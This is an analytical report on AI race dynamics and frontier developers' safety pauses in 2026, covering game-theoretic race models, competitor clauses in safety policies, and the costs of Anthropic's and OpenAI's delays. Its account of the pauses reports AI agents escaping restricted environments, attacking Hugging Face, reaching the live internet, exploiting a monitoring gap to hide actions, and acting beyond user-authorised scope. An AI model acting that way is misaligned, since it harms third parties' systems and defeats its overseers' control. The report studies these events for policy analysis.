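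Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out how much danger it would take to slow down two companies that care only about profit. Each company chooses its speed of development at every moment, up to a maximum of 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike and end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

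The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how risky it is to keep racing from the point where capability and safety are equal.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is stable.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two limits are 0.5 and 1, and the range between them resembles the assurance game. In one example in that range, with a hazard of 0.9, both companies would prefer to slow down. But a small leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down first, so it races for a gain of 1.5 per cent.

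Below the lower limit, each company profits more when they all race than when they all pace themselves, so they face no dilemma and would not want an agreement, although the public might. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader also keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth while waiting for safety to catch up, and the danger would continue during the wait.

### Racing to the precipice

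The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is high, skill matters much more than risk-taking.

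The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost:

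s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ is at least en.

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when μ = 3 and e = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Their own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

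More teams and more knowledge both raise the danger. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a leader with a rival just behind it takes almost no precautions. Enmity matters at least as much as the number of teams and what they know. If e falls to 0.5, the risks for five teams drop to 0, 17 and 33 per cent.

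However, extra teams lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if skill matters little and teams don't much mind a rival winning.

The result about knowledge comes from a race in which teams choose their safety once and can't respond to each other, so it may not count against plans that rely on openness. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that can watch and respond to each other, and find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide a new model for some months, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by cheating. Both results can hold, because OpenAI's published perplexity scores may show a rival that it needs to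 hurry when there is no agreement, but under an agreement they would help the companies check that nobody was cheating. Unfortunately, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. His model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served the companies' joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 per cent. If the companies had to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety but could still race, the chance would be 54 per cent.

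When only one company in the model adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to every company. Each company considers only its own share of the danger it adds, while speed improves its odds of winning the prize. Each company races harder when there are more competitors. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

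These figures are less reliable than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's worked example, and he set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at a speed he had assumed. His model can show how much a common rule would achieve if companies were racing that way, but it isn't evidence that they are.

### How close the race is

In the model from Armstrong and colleagues, a close rival makes the leader less careful if everyone's capability is known, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can make the leader more willing to slow down, because the rival will catch up sooner. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) offers some evidence on how close rivals are, using an index that combines many tests of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long as four months.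 From February 2024 to July 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

The count includes cases where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks before. Some changes may also be noise. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with margins of error that overlap almost completely. The index does show that a company that stopped for two months could easily lose its place. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the company would fall more than two points behind that trend.

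Companies that often lose the lead may be tempted to take risks to regain it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also based their choices on their opponent's earlier ones. They didn't answer to a board or risk a real disaster, so this is only modest evidence about companies.

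Reports of shortened safety testing would be more direct evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review, says companies often cut planned safety evaluations short when a competitor announces a breakthrough. To confirm this for a particular model, we would need the testing plan from before the competitor's announcement, and companies rarely publish those plans.

Spending is harder to interpret. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceXAI makes any delay expensive, but the company also needs chips to serve its customers and would buy many of them even if nobody were racing.

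### "Better us than them"

A company may also refuse to stop because it thinks that its rivals would do more harm. The argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build very capable AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. The company that leads will have a large influence on how safely it happens.
3. We would lead more safely than the rival that would replace us.
4. If we stopped, that rival would take the lead and would not become much more careful.
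5. Our taking part does not speed up the race so much that it cancels the benefit.

Anthropic gave a version of this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause and said that a "collective action problem" had driven the change. In a later edition of the same policy, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but it also said this situation had not yet arisen.

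Roger Dearnaley illustrated the argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In his example, a company thinks that things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it leads and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then improve the odds only if it raised the rival's chance of success by more than 20 percentage points.

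The calculation compares a company that is sure to lead with one that is sure not to, but no frontier developer is sure to lead. If five companies have equal chances of leading, and the other four would each give a 60 per cent chance of a good outcome, racing produces a good outcome 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64 per cent of the time. Stopping lowers that chance by only 4 points, so a much smaller effect on rivals would make it worthwhile. The loss also depends on which rival would lead instead, and this may not be the most reckless competitor the company has in mind. If the next in line would give a 75 per cent chance, even a company that was sure to lead would lose only 5 points by stopping.

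Each company also judges its own safety and has a strong incentive to judge it generously. If two companies each believe they are 20 points safer than the other, at least one is wrong. Outsiders have little evidence for deciding which, and no company stands out as safe in the public record. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had escaped their control too, as Senator Bernie Sanders noted in a letter Mowshowitz reprints. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

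A company that really has invested more in safety has a better case for refusing to slow down, but its lead in safety can make the race worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that arises when rivals have different risks of losing control of their AI. Its preliminary analysis suggests that unequal spending on safety research can create the trap by making it more important that the safer side wins. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a company's belief that it is the safer side would appear as enmity, since a company that distrusts its rivals values their success less. Enmity leads every team to take fewer precautions.

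If every company accepts the argument for racing, they all race, and each company's own odds of a safe outcome get worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain in *Against racing to AGI* that developers who hurry spend less time at each level of capability, so they do less safety research before reaching the next. A company that would have had an 80 per cent chance of a safe outcome with time to spare might have only 55 per cent in a hurry, which is worse than the 60 per cent it feared from its rival. The company should compare its own odds under pressure with its rival's odds if the pressure eased.

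A developer that stops could ease that pressure. In *Racing to the Precipice*, when every team's capability is known, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. If the second team drops out and the third is far behind, the leader can therefore be more careful, but one exit changes very little when three more companies are close behind. US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Any one of them can therefore expect the race to stay close if it leaves.

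The political effect could be larger. Suppose a stop might lead to a binding pause for everyone, and such a pause would give a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome. With the original figures, stopping is the better choice if the chance of a binding pause is above two in three. For the company with only a one-in-five chance of leading, the threshold is 13 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance of a binding pause. A dramatic stop by a leading company might alarm legislators, but they might also take it for a publicity stunt. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, one of the first commenters on StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing".

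Another of Amodei's reasons against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a serious objection to a long pause by all American companies. It is much weaker against a short one, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. If a single American company stopped for a few months, another American company would probably benefit.

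The argument also sets no limit on the risk a developer would accept. A company with a 30 per cent chance of producing a good outcome would keep racing a rival with a 10 per cent chance, even though it expected disaster. Amodei does set a limit, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice this and then stop.

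### The race to the top

Amodei calls his case for competing at the frontier the "Race to the Top." He argues that a company that behaves responsibly should make its rivals behave better too, by publishing safety techniques they can adopt and by attracting people who care about good practice. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports similar effects with customers and the media. A company therefore gains something from being careful even when its competitors are not, so it loses less by holding back.

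Amodei is the only source for the claim that this happens "almost without fail", but the claim is consistent with OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators. Musk made no such promise for xAI in his reply, so the pressure is not equally strong on every developer.

Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards good practice and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because the "top" Anthropic has reached is still badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei concedes this, though he says the effect is weaker.

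That concession weakens the case for staying in front, but it doesn't show that a company could stop altogether and keep its influence. Neither man has evidence on how much influence a company would lose by falling six months behind.

The race to the top also spreads some practices more easily than others. A rival can copy a safety technique or admit evaluators without giving up its position, and may win recruits by doing so, but if it copies a slowdown it gives up some of its lead and may lose recruits, since many of the best researchers want to work on the most capable models. Amodei wants legislation, rather than imitation, to set speed limits on AI that improves itself and to pace the frontier. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

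## Pausing: what developers promised and what they did

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, regardless of what its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted models by their dangerous capabilities into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each level required its own safeguards. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it had the required safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards were ready.

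Anthropic's restrictions applied even if it was losing ground to a competitor. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then it would consult governments before loosening the restrictions. This commitment and OpenAI's Charter are the clearest written offers of unilateral restraint by frontier developers.

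In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

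### Seoul and the competitor clauses

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul in May 2024 not to develop or deploy models above their own risk thresholds. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* required each company to publish its thresholds, and its plan for staying below them, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

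The companies made no exception for careless rivals. But each company sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own safeguards, and the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise. For example, one company might stop training when a model gives a novice any real help with a biological weapon, while another waits until the model can guide the novice through every step. Both would be keeping the promise, even if the second kept training for a year after the first stopped.

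The frameworks that companies published afterwards brought rivals back in. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has a pause rule for models at its highest risk level, Critical. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. The framework also has a competitor clause. If OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, on three conditions:

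- it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it says publicly that it is making the change;
- it stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to back this up.

These conditions are stricter than they might have been, but they would not prevent a gradual decline. Suppose five companies have this clause and protect their models to level 8 on a scale of 10. A sixth company then releases a model protected to level 3. Each of the five could drop to level 4 and truthfully say it was more careful than the sixth. Each could also argue that its own change added little risk because the dangerous capability was already on the market, although the five changes together might add a lot.

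Google DeepMind was vaguer. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, but it didn't say how many others or how similar. Meta's framework from the same month needs no separate clause about other developers, because Meta measures how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and its model no longer does that once a rival's model offers the same help.

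By early 2025, four of the leading developers had written policies that allowed them to relax their commitments depending on what a rival did. Several of the sixteen Seoul promises were therefore conditional, so a planner could not count them all as offers of unilateral restraint.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer required it to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the stricter safeguards into the second category. In place of the pledge to pause, Anthropic promised to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

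Under Appendix A, which covers competitors, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone. Without a significant lead, it has no such duty, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The appendix resembles Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. It may require little of Anthropic, which decides for itself whether a lead is significant. If a typical stay at the top lasts about seven weeks, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, a company that pauses only while it leads will rarely have to pause for long.

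Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that it could not meet the strictest security standards without government help, and that governments had not passed the laws it had hoped its example would encourage.

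Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The accusation is strong because the pledge was valuable only if it held when a pause would hurt the company. For more than two years, Anthropic enjoyed the trust of recruits, customers and legislators and never announced a pause under the pledge. It then withdrew the pledge as its models approached capabilities that might have triggered a pause.

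Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, defended the change. He argued that a rigid promise to pause gives staff a reason to persuade themselves that a model has not crossed the line, and that a company free to continue can more easily admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This is a reasonable argument about honesty, and outsiders can use the risk reports to test it. But for a planner who needed the pause itself, the revision was still a defection, meaning a failure to keep a constraint that the plan counts on, even though Anthropic made the change openly.

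Anthropic later said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the pledge before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up, because it expected the two to conflict.

### What stopped in 2026

Developers then paused or delayed work at least eight times in 2026. The table leaves out holds that lack a clear date.

| Developer and date | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Length | Stated cost | Who could verify |
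|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | Sales of other models | Its own judgement | About four months | Much of a lead of several months | Anyone could see the release date; only Anthropic knew when the model was ready |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for deployment; its largest planned training run | Other work and sales | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | No figure | OpenAI |
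| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning | Other training and sales | Its models reached real systems during faulty tests | Several weeks | No figure | Anthropic; outside testers for the evaluations |
| Meta, by September | Launch of a Muse model | No details | Safety and security concerns | No figure | No figure | Meta |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Sales of released models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | "A real competitive cost", no figure | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research had not verified the repairs |
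| OpenAI, from late September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No end date at the announcement | No figure | Anyone could see that the model was not on sale; only OpenAI saw the tests |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research; sales of current models | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | "Very substantial", no figure | Anthropic; embedded evaluators, if they have the records |
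| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Its use in safety and security work | No incident | 14 days per model | No figure | As above |

OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company stopped this work for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while it secured its research environments and monitored more of what happened in them. OpenAI said that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

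The pause rule in OpenAI's framework also became relevant that month. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest risk level, in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). After some weeks of restricted work, OpenAI classed the model as Critical on 1 September and began supplying it to selected customers two days later. Only a small group of testers received its full hacking abilities.

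#### How the September pause ended

OpenAI ended its second pause on 1 October, after 11 days, when it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not tell the public until 23 October, three weeks later.

During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some of them reached the live internet through unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The company fixed the problems they found, blocked internet access and improved its ability to shut agents down. It also reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to the people who maintain it.

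There is outside evidence that OpenAI had good reason to pause, but not that it was ready to resume. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

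OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI tested the model and held it back because of the result, which is roughly how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back, since few businesses would want to give an agent access to their systems if it might exceed its instructions.

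#### Anthropic's earlier pauses

Anthropic's summer pauses also followed trouble with its own models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's longest delay of the year involved Mythos. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches. This is probably the best example supporting Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The delay cost Anthropic four months of sales, and a rival could use the time to catch up. But a developer that delays a release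 can still use the model internally, including to help build the next one, so it may lose less of its lead in research than in the market.

### The delay from November to January

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had chosen to require better alignment and better protection of its model weights (the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves) before training the next generation. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if progress was not good enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

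Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was already holding back some finished models. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model while it ran more tests. Customers could still buy Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which had come out on 9 November.

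The delay may not have been new. In its share filing of 26 October, Anthropic had disclosed that it was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Tech Trenches treats the two as one delay, which Anthropic described first to investors as a risk and then to the public as leadership. This is likely, since the purpose and length match, but Anthropic could have delayed pretraining twice. If there was only one delay, Anthropic decided on it before its shares were on sale, and while it was telling investors that its call for pacing did not describe its own timelines.

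#### How much progress it costs

Six weeks is a long time in such a close race. Amodei adds that US developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. METR, which had recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic would lose about as much progress by stopping completely for six weeks as it would have lost by stopping for twelve weeks in 2025.

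But Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that Anthropic had not paused smaller-scale research, which would let it make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the remaining delay using a model from his group, the AI Futures Project, of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it. In that model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher.

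Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic's next model might arrive a month late, which would matter to customers. Dangerous capabilities could come from a later model, whose date depends on research that has continued throughout and on what other companies do. Lifland's measure is the relevant one for a plan that uses a pause to gain time, and by that measure the delay gains very little. His estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about the value of research without a new large model, but even if the true figure were five times higher, the gain would be about two weeks.

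The 14-day wait received less attention than the delay but may matter more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Each better model speeds up work on the next, so a short wait at every step adds up. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

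The wait is an experiment, though, and much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It also exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Anthropic would have to decide whether each project makes models safer or more capable, and much research does both. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides this for itself.

Moving staff may be the largest sacrifice. Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that make its models more capable. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Their absence will slow capabilities work for as long as they stay away, whereas the idle time before a training run lasts only weeks. The company also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models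 and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Some of this serves Anthropic's own interests. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets a product worth billions, so any developer has a commercial reason to protect the weights. Under the test for cost, security work and delay count as a sacrifice only where they exceed what a prudent business would have chosen. Alignment work has commercial value too, but customers were already buying Anthropic's existing models, so the higher standard for the next one is better evidence of restraint.

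#### How much money it costs

Anthropic has not quantified the delay. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also disclosed there that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the last quarter's revenue, so it has a lot to lose by delaying a new one.

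If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 45 per cent and the delay pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue would be roughly 16 per cent lower than without the delay, or $2.7 billion on the third quarter's $16.8 billion. The real loss is probably smaller, because existing models will keep winning customers and Anthropic will make up some of the time. It could be larger if customers who leave for a better model don't come back. The loss would come months after the pause, when the delayed model would have gone on sale.

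#### Whether anyone could check

Nobody outside Anthropic has published the original training schedule. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a set of models and would now be using its computing power for later stages of training anyway. The releases of 9 November make this plausible. In that case, the delay would be little or no sacrifice for Anthropic.

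There are also reasons to believe the announcement. Anthropic could face legal action over a false statement in its share filing, which is why even Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. Another commenter argued that an employee would expose a fake pause, and a third that Anthropic would be sacrificing its reputation for a very small gain. These are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic lied outright, but weaker reasons to doubt that it described the pause generously, for example by counting from a planned start date that it would probably have missed.

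An embedded evaluator could settle the matter by comparing the training plans from before the decision with the records of how Anthropic used its chips in December. Anthropic has begun to host such evaluators and could let them publish the comparison.

### Rivals and the stock market

None of this persuaded Anthropic's main rivals to pause too. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, the month in which Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining. Anthropic announced the delay only on the last day of that month, so the release is little evidence of how Google reacted. It does show the risk Anthropic took, because a competitor was selling a newer model while Anthropic's next one was delayed.

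Altman and Brockman published their two principles within hours of Amodei's essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The pause they cited had ended two months earlier. Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, estimated that safety problems in the autumn had already slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay. The lengths are comparable, since OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning totalled 25 days and its largest run was also on hold for part of August. However, OpenAI paused in response to failures, not to match a rival's restraint.

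In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A common rule would be less necessary if companies reliably delayed dangerous models on their own, but Zuckerberg's example is a delay that Meta chose based on its own judgment of the concerns.

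Chinese developers may gain less from an American pause than Amodei's comparison suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, rather than six or seven, if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy proven American methods. When American companies release later, Chinese ones have less to learn from, so the gap shrinks by less than the length of the delay. This argument assumes that all the US companies slow down. If only Anthropic does, Chinese developers can still learn from OpenAI and Google, and those two are the main threat to Anthropic's position.

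#### The rise in Anthropic's shares

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent and closed at $106.45. The company had been worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price of $83 a share, so the rise added roughly $260 billion to its value. Tech Trenches concludes that the market did not treat the six weeks as a cost.

That conclusion is too strong. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that same day, and funds that track an index must buy the shares it contains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Investors had started buying before the news. The shares had risen by about 11 per cent on the previous Friday and were up more than 3 per cent before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches*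 (2026), published about a quarter of an hour before Axios's story on the delay.

Large swings were also normal for this stock. It opened at $111.50 on 19 November, then fell below $83 and recovered within its first two weeks, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026). If the delay was the one in the October filing, investors already knew about it and had little reason to change their minds.

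To measure the cost from the share price, we would have to know where the shares would have closed without the announcement. Even then, the price would reflect both the lost sales and whatever else investors inferred from the essay, such as a lower risk of a disastrous accident or a better chance of regulation that suits Anthropic. The shares could therefore rise even if the cost was large. Still, investors did not visibly punish the company, which may make its directors less afraid of the next delay.

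### Did the companies pay?

There is a good case that frontier developers have stopped important work while their rivals carried on. Anthropic kept a leading model off the market for four months and delayed training another when, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models twice in two months and cancelled a planned release. Before 2026 a sceptic could have said that no frontier developer would ever do this, but that is no longer tenable unless several companies have lied about what they did.

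Anthropic's delay came nine months after the company withdrew its pledge to pause. Amodei described the steps as voluntary and unilateral. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace the frontier alone and was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, the company announced a step that went somewhat further than he had expected. Anthropic's written policies were therefore a poor guide to its conduct, since it never used the pledge while it was in force and then accepted a delay after withdrawing it.

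There are also good reasons not to read much into these pauses. OpenAI's two pauses in training and Anthropic's summer ones followed incidents in which the companies' models had got out of their control. Any business would stop to repair a system that was attacking other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. We can't tell how many of OpenAI's 25 days went beyond what any business would have done. Anthropic's decisions on Mythos and on pretraining are better evidence of willingness to accept constraints because they followed no known incident, but we also depend most on the company's own account of them.

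Every pause was also partial. None of the companies stopped research into better methods, and none is known to have lost its place among the leaders as a result. The longest delay affected the release of a model that already existed, while the pauses in training lasted between 11 days and several weeks. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The limited pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about whether a company would accept that.

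The companies also decided for themselves when to start again. OpenAI judged its own repairs, and Anthropic will judge in January whether its alignment and security are good enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its near-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes faces circumstances that compel its choice in ways that are hard to see. Outsiders can't yet tell which of these best describes the November delay.

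January will be a better test. Suppose Anthropic's chips are ready, its shareholders are watching and it is losing customers to a rival's new model, but it finds its safeguards still inadequate. If it extends the delay and lets an evaluator confirm the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that it will bear a serious loss. If it starts on time, we will need to know whether it met the standard it set in November or changed it.

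## Sharing information and admitting outside evaluators

Outsiders couldn't check most of the pauses of 2026 because the developers kept their training schedules and test records private. Plans that rely on restraint usually need developers to share this information, along with accident reports, their protections against model theft, and how fast their unreleased models are improving.

A developer that publishes a bad test result takes on legal risk and may put off customers. A full description of its security helps a thief prepare. Sharing data on internal progress may hurt the developer most, because a rival that learns which methods worked can skip the experiments that failed. An outside evaluator with wide access might learn any of this, and the developer can't control what the evaluator concludes.

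Developers lose little by sharing other kinds of information. Publishing a model's score on a coding benchmark, for example, serves as advertising. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on some jailbreaking tests, which try to get round a model's safeguards. Both companies risked some embarrassment, but they gave away few secrets because the models were already public. By the time they published, each had released a newer model that it described as improved.

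### The White House commitments of 2023

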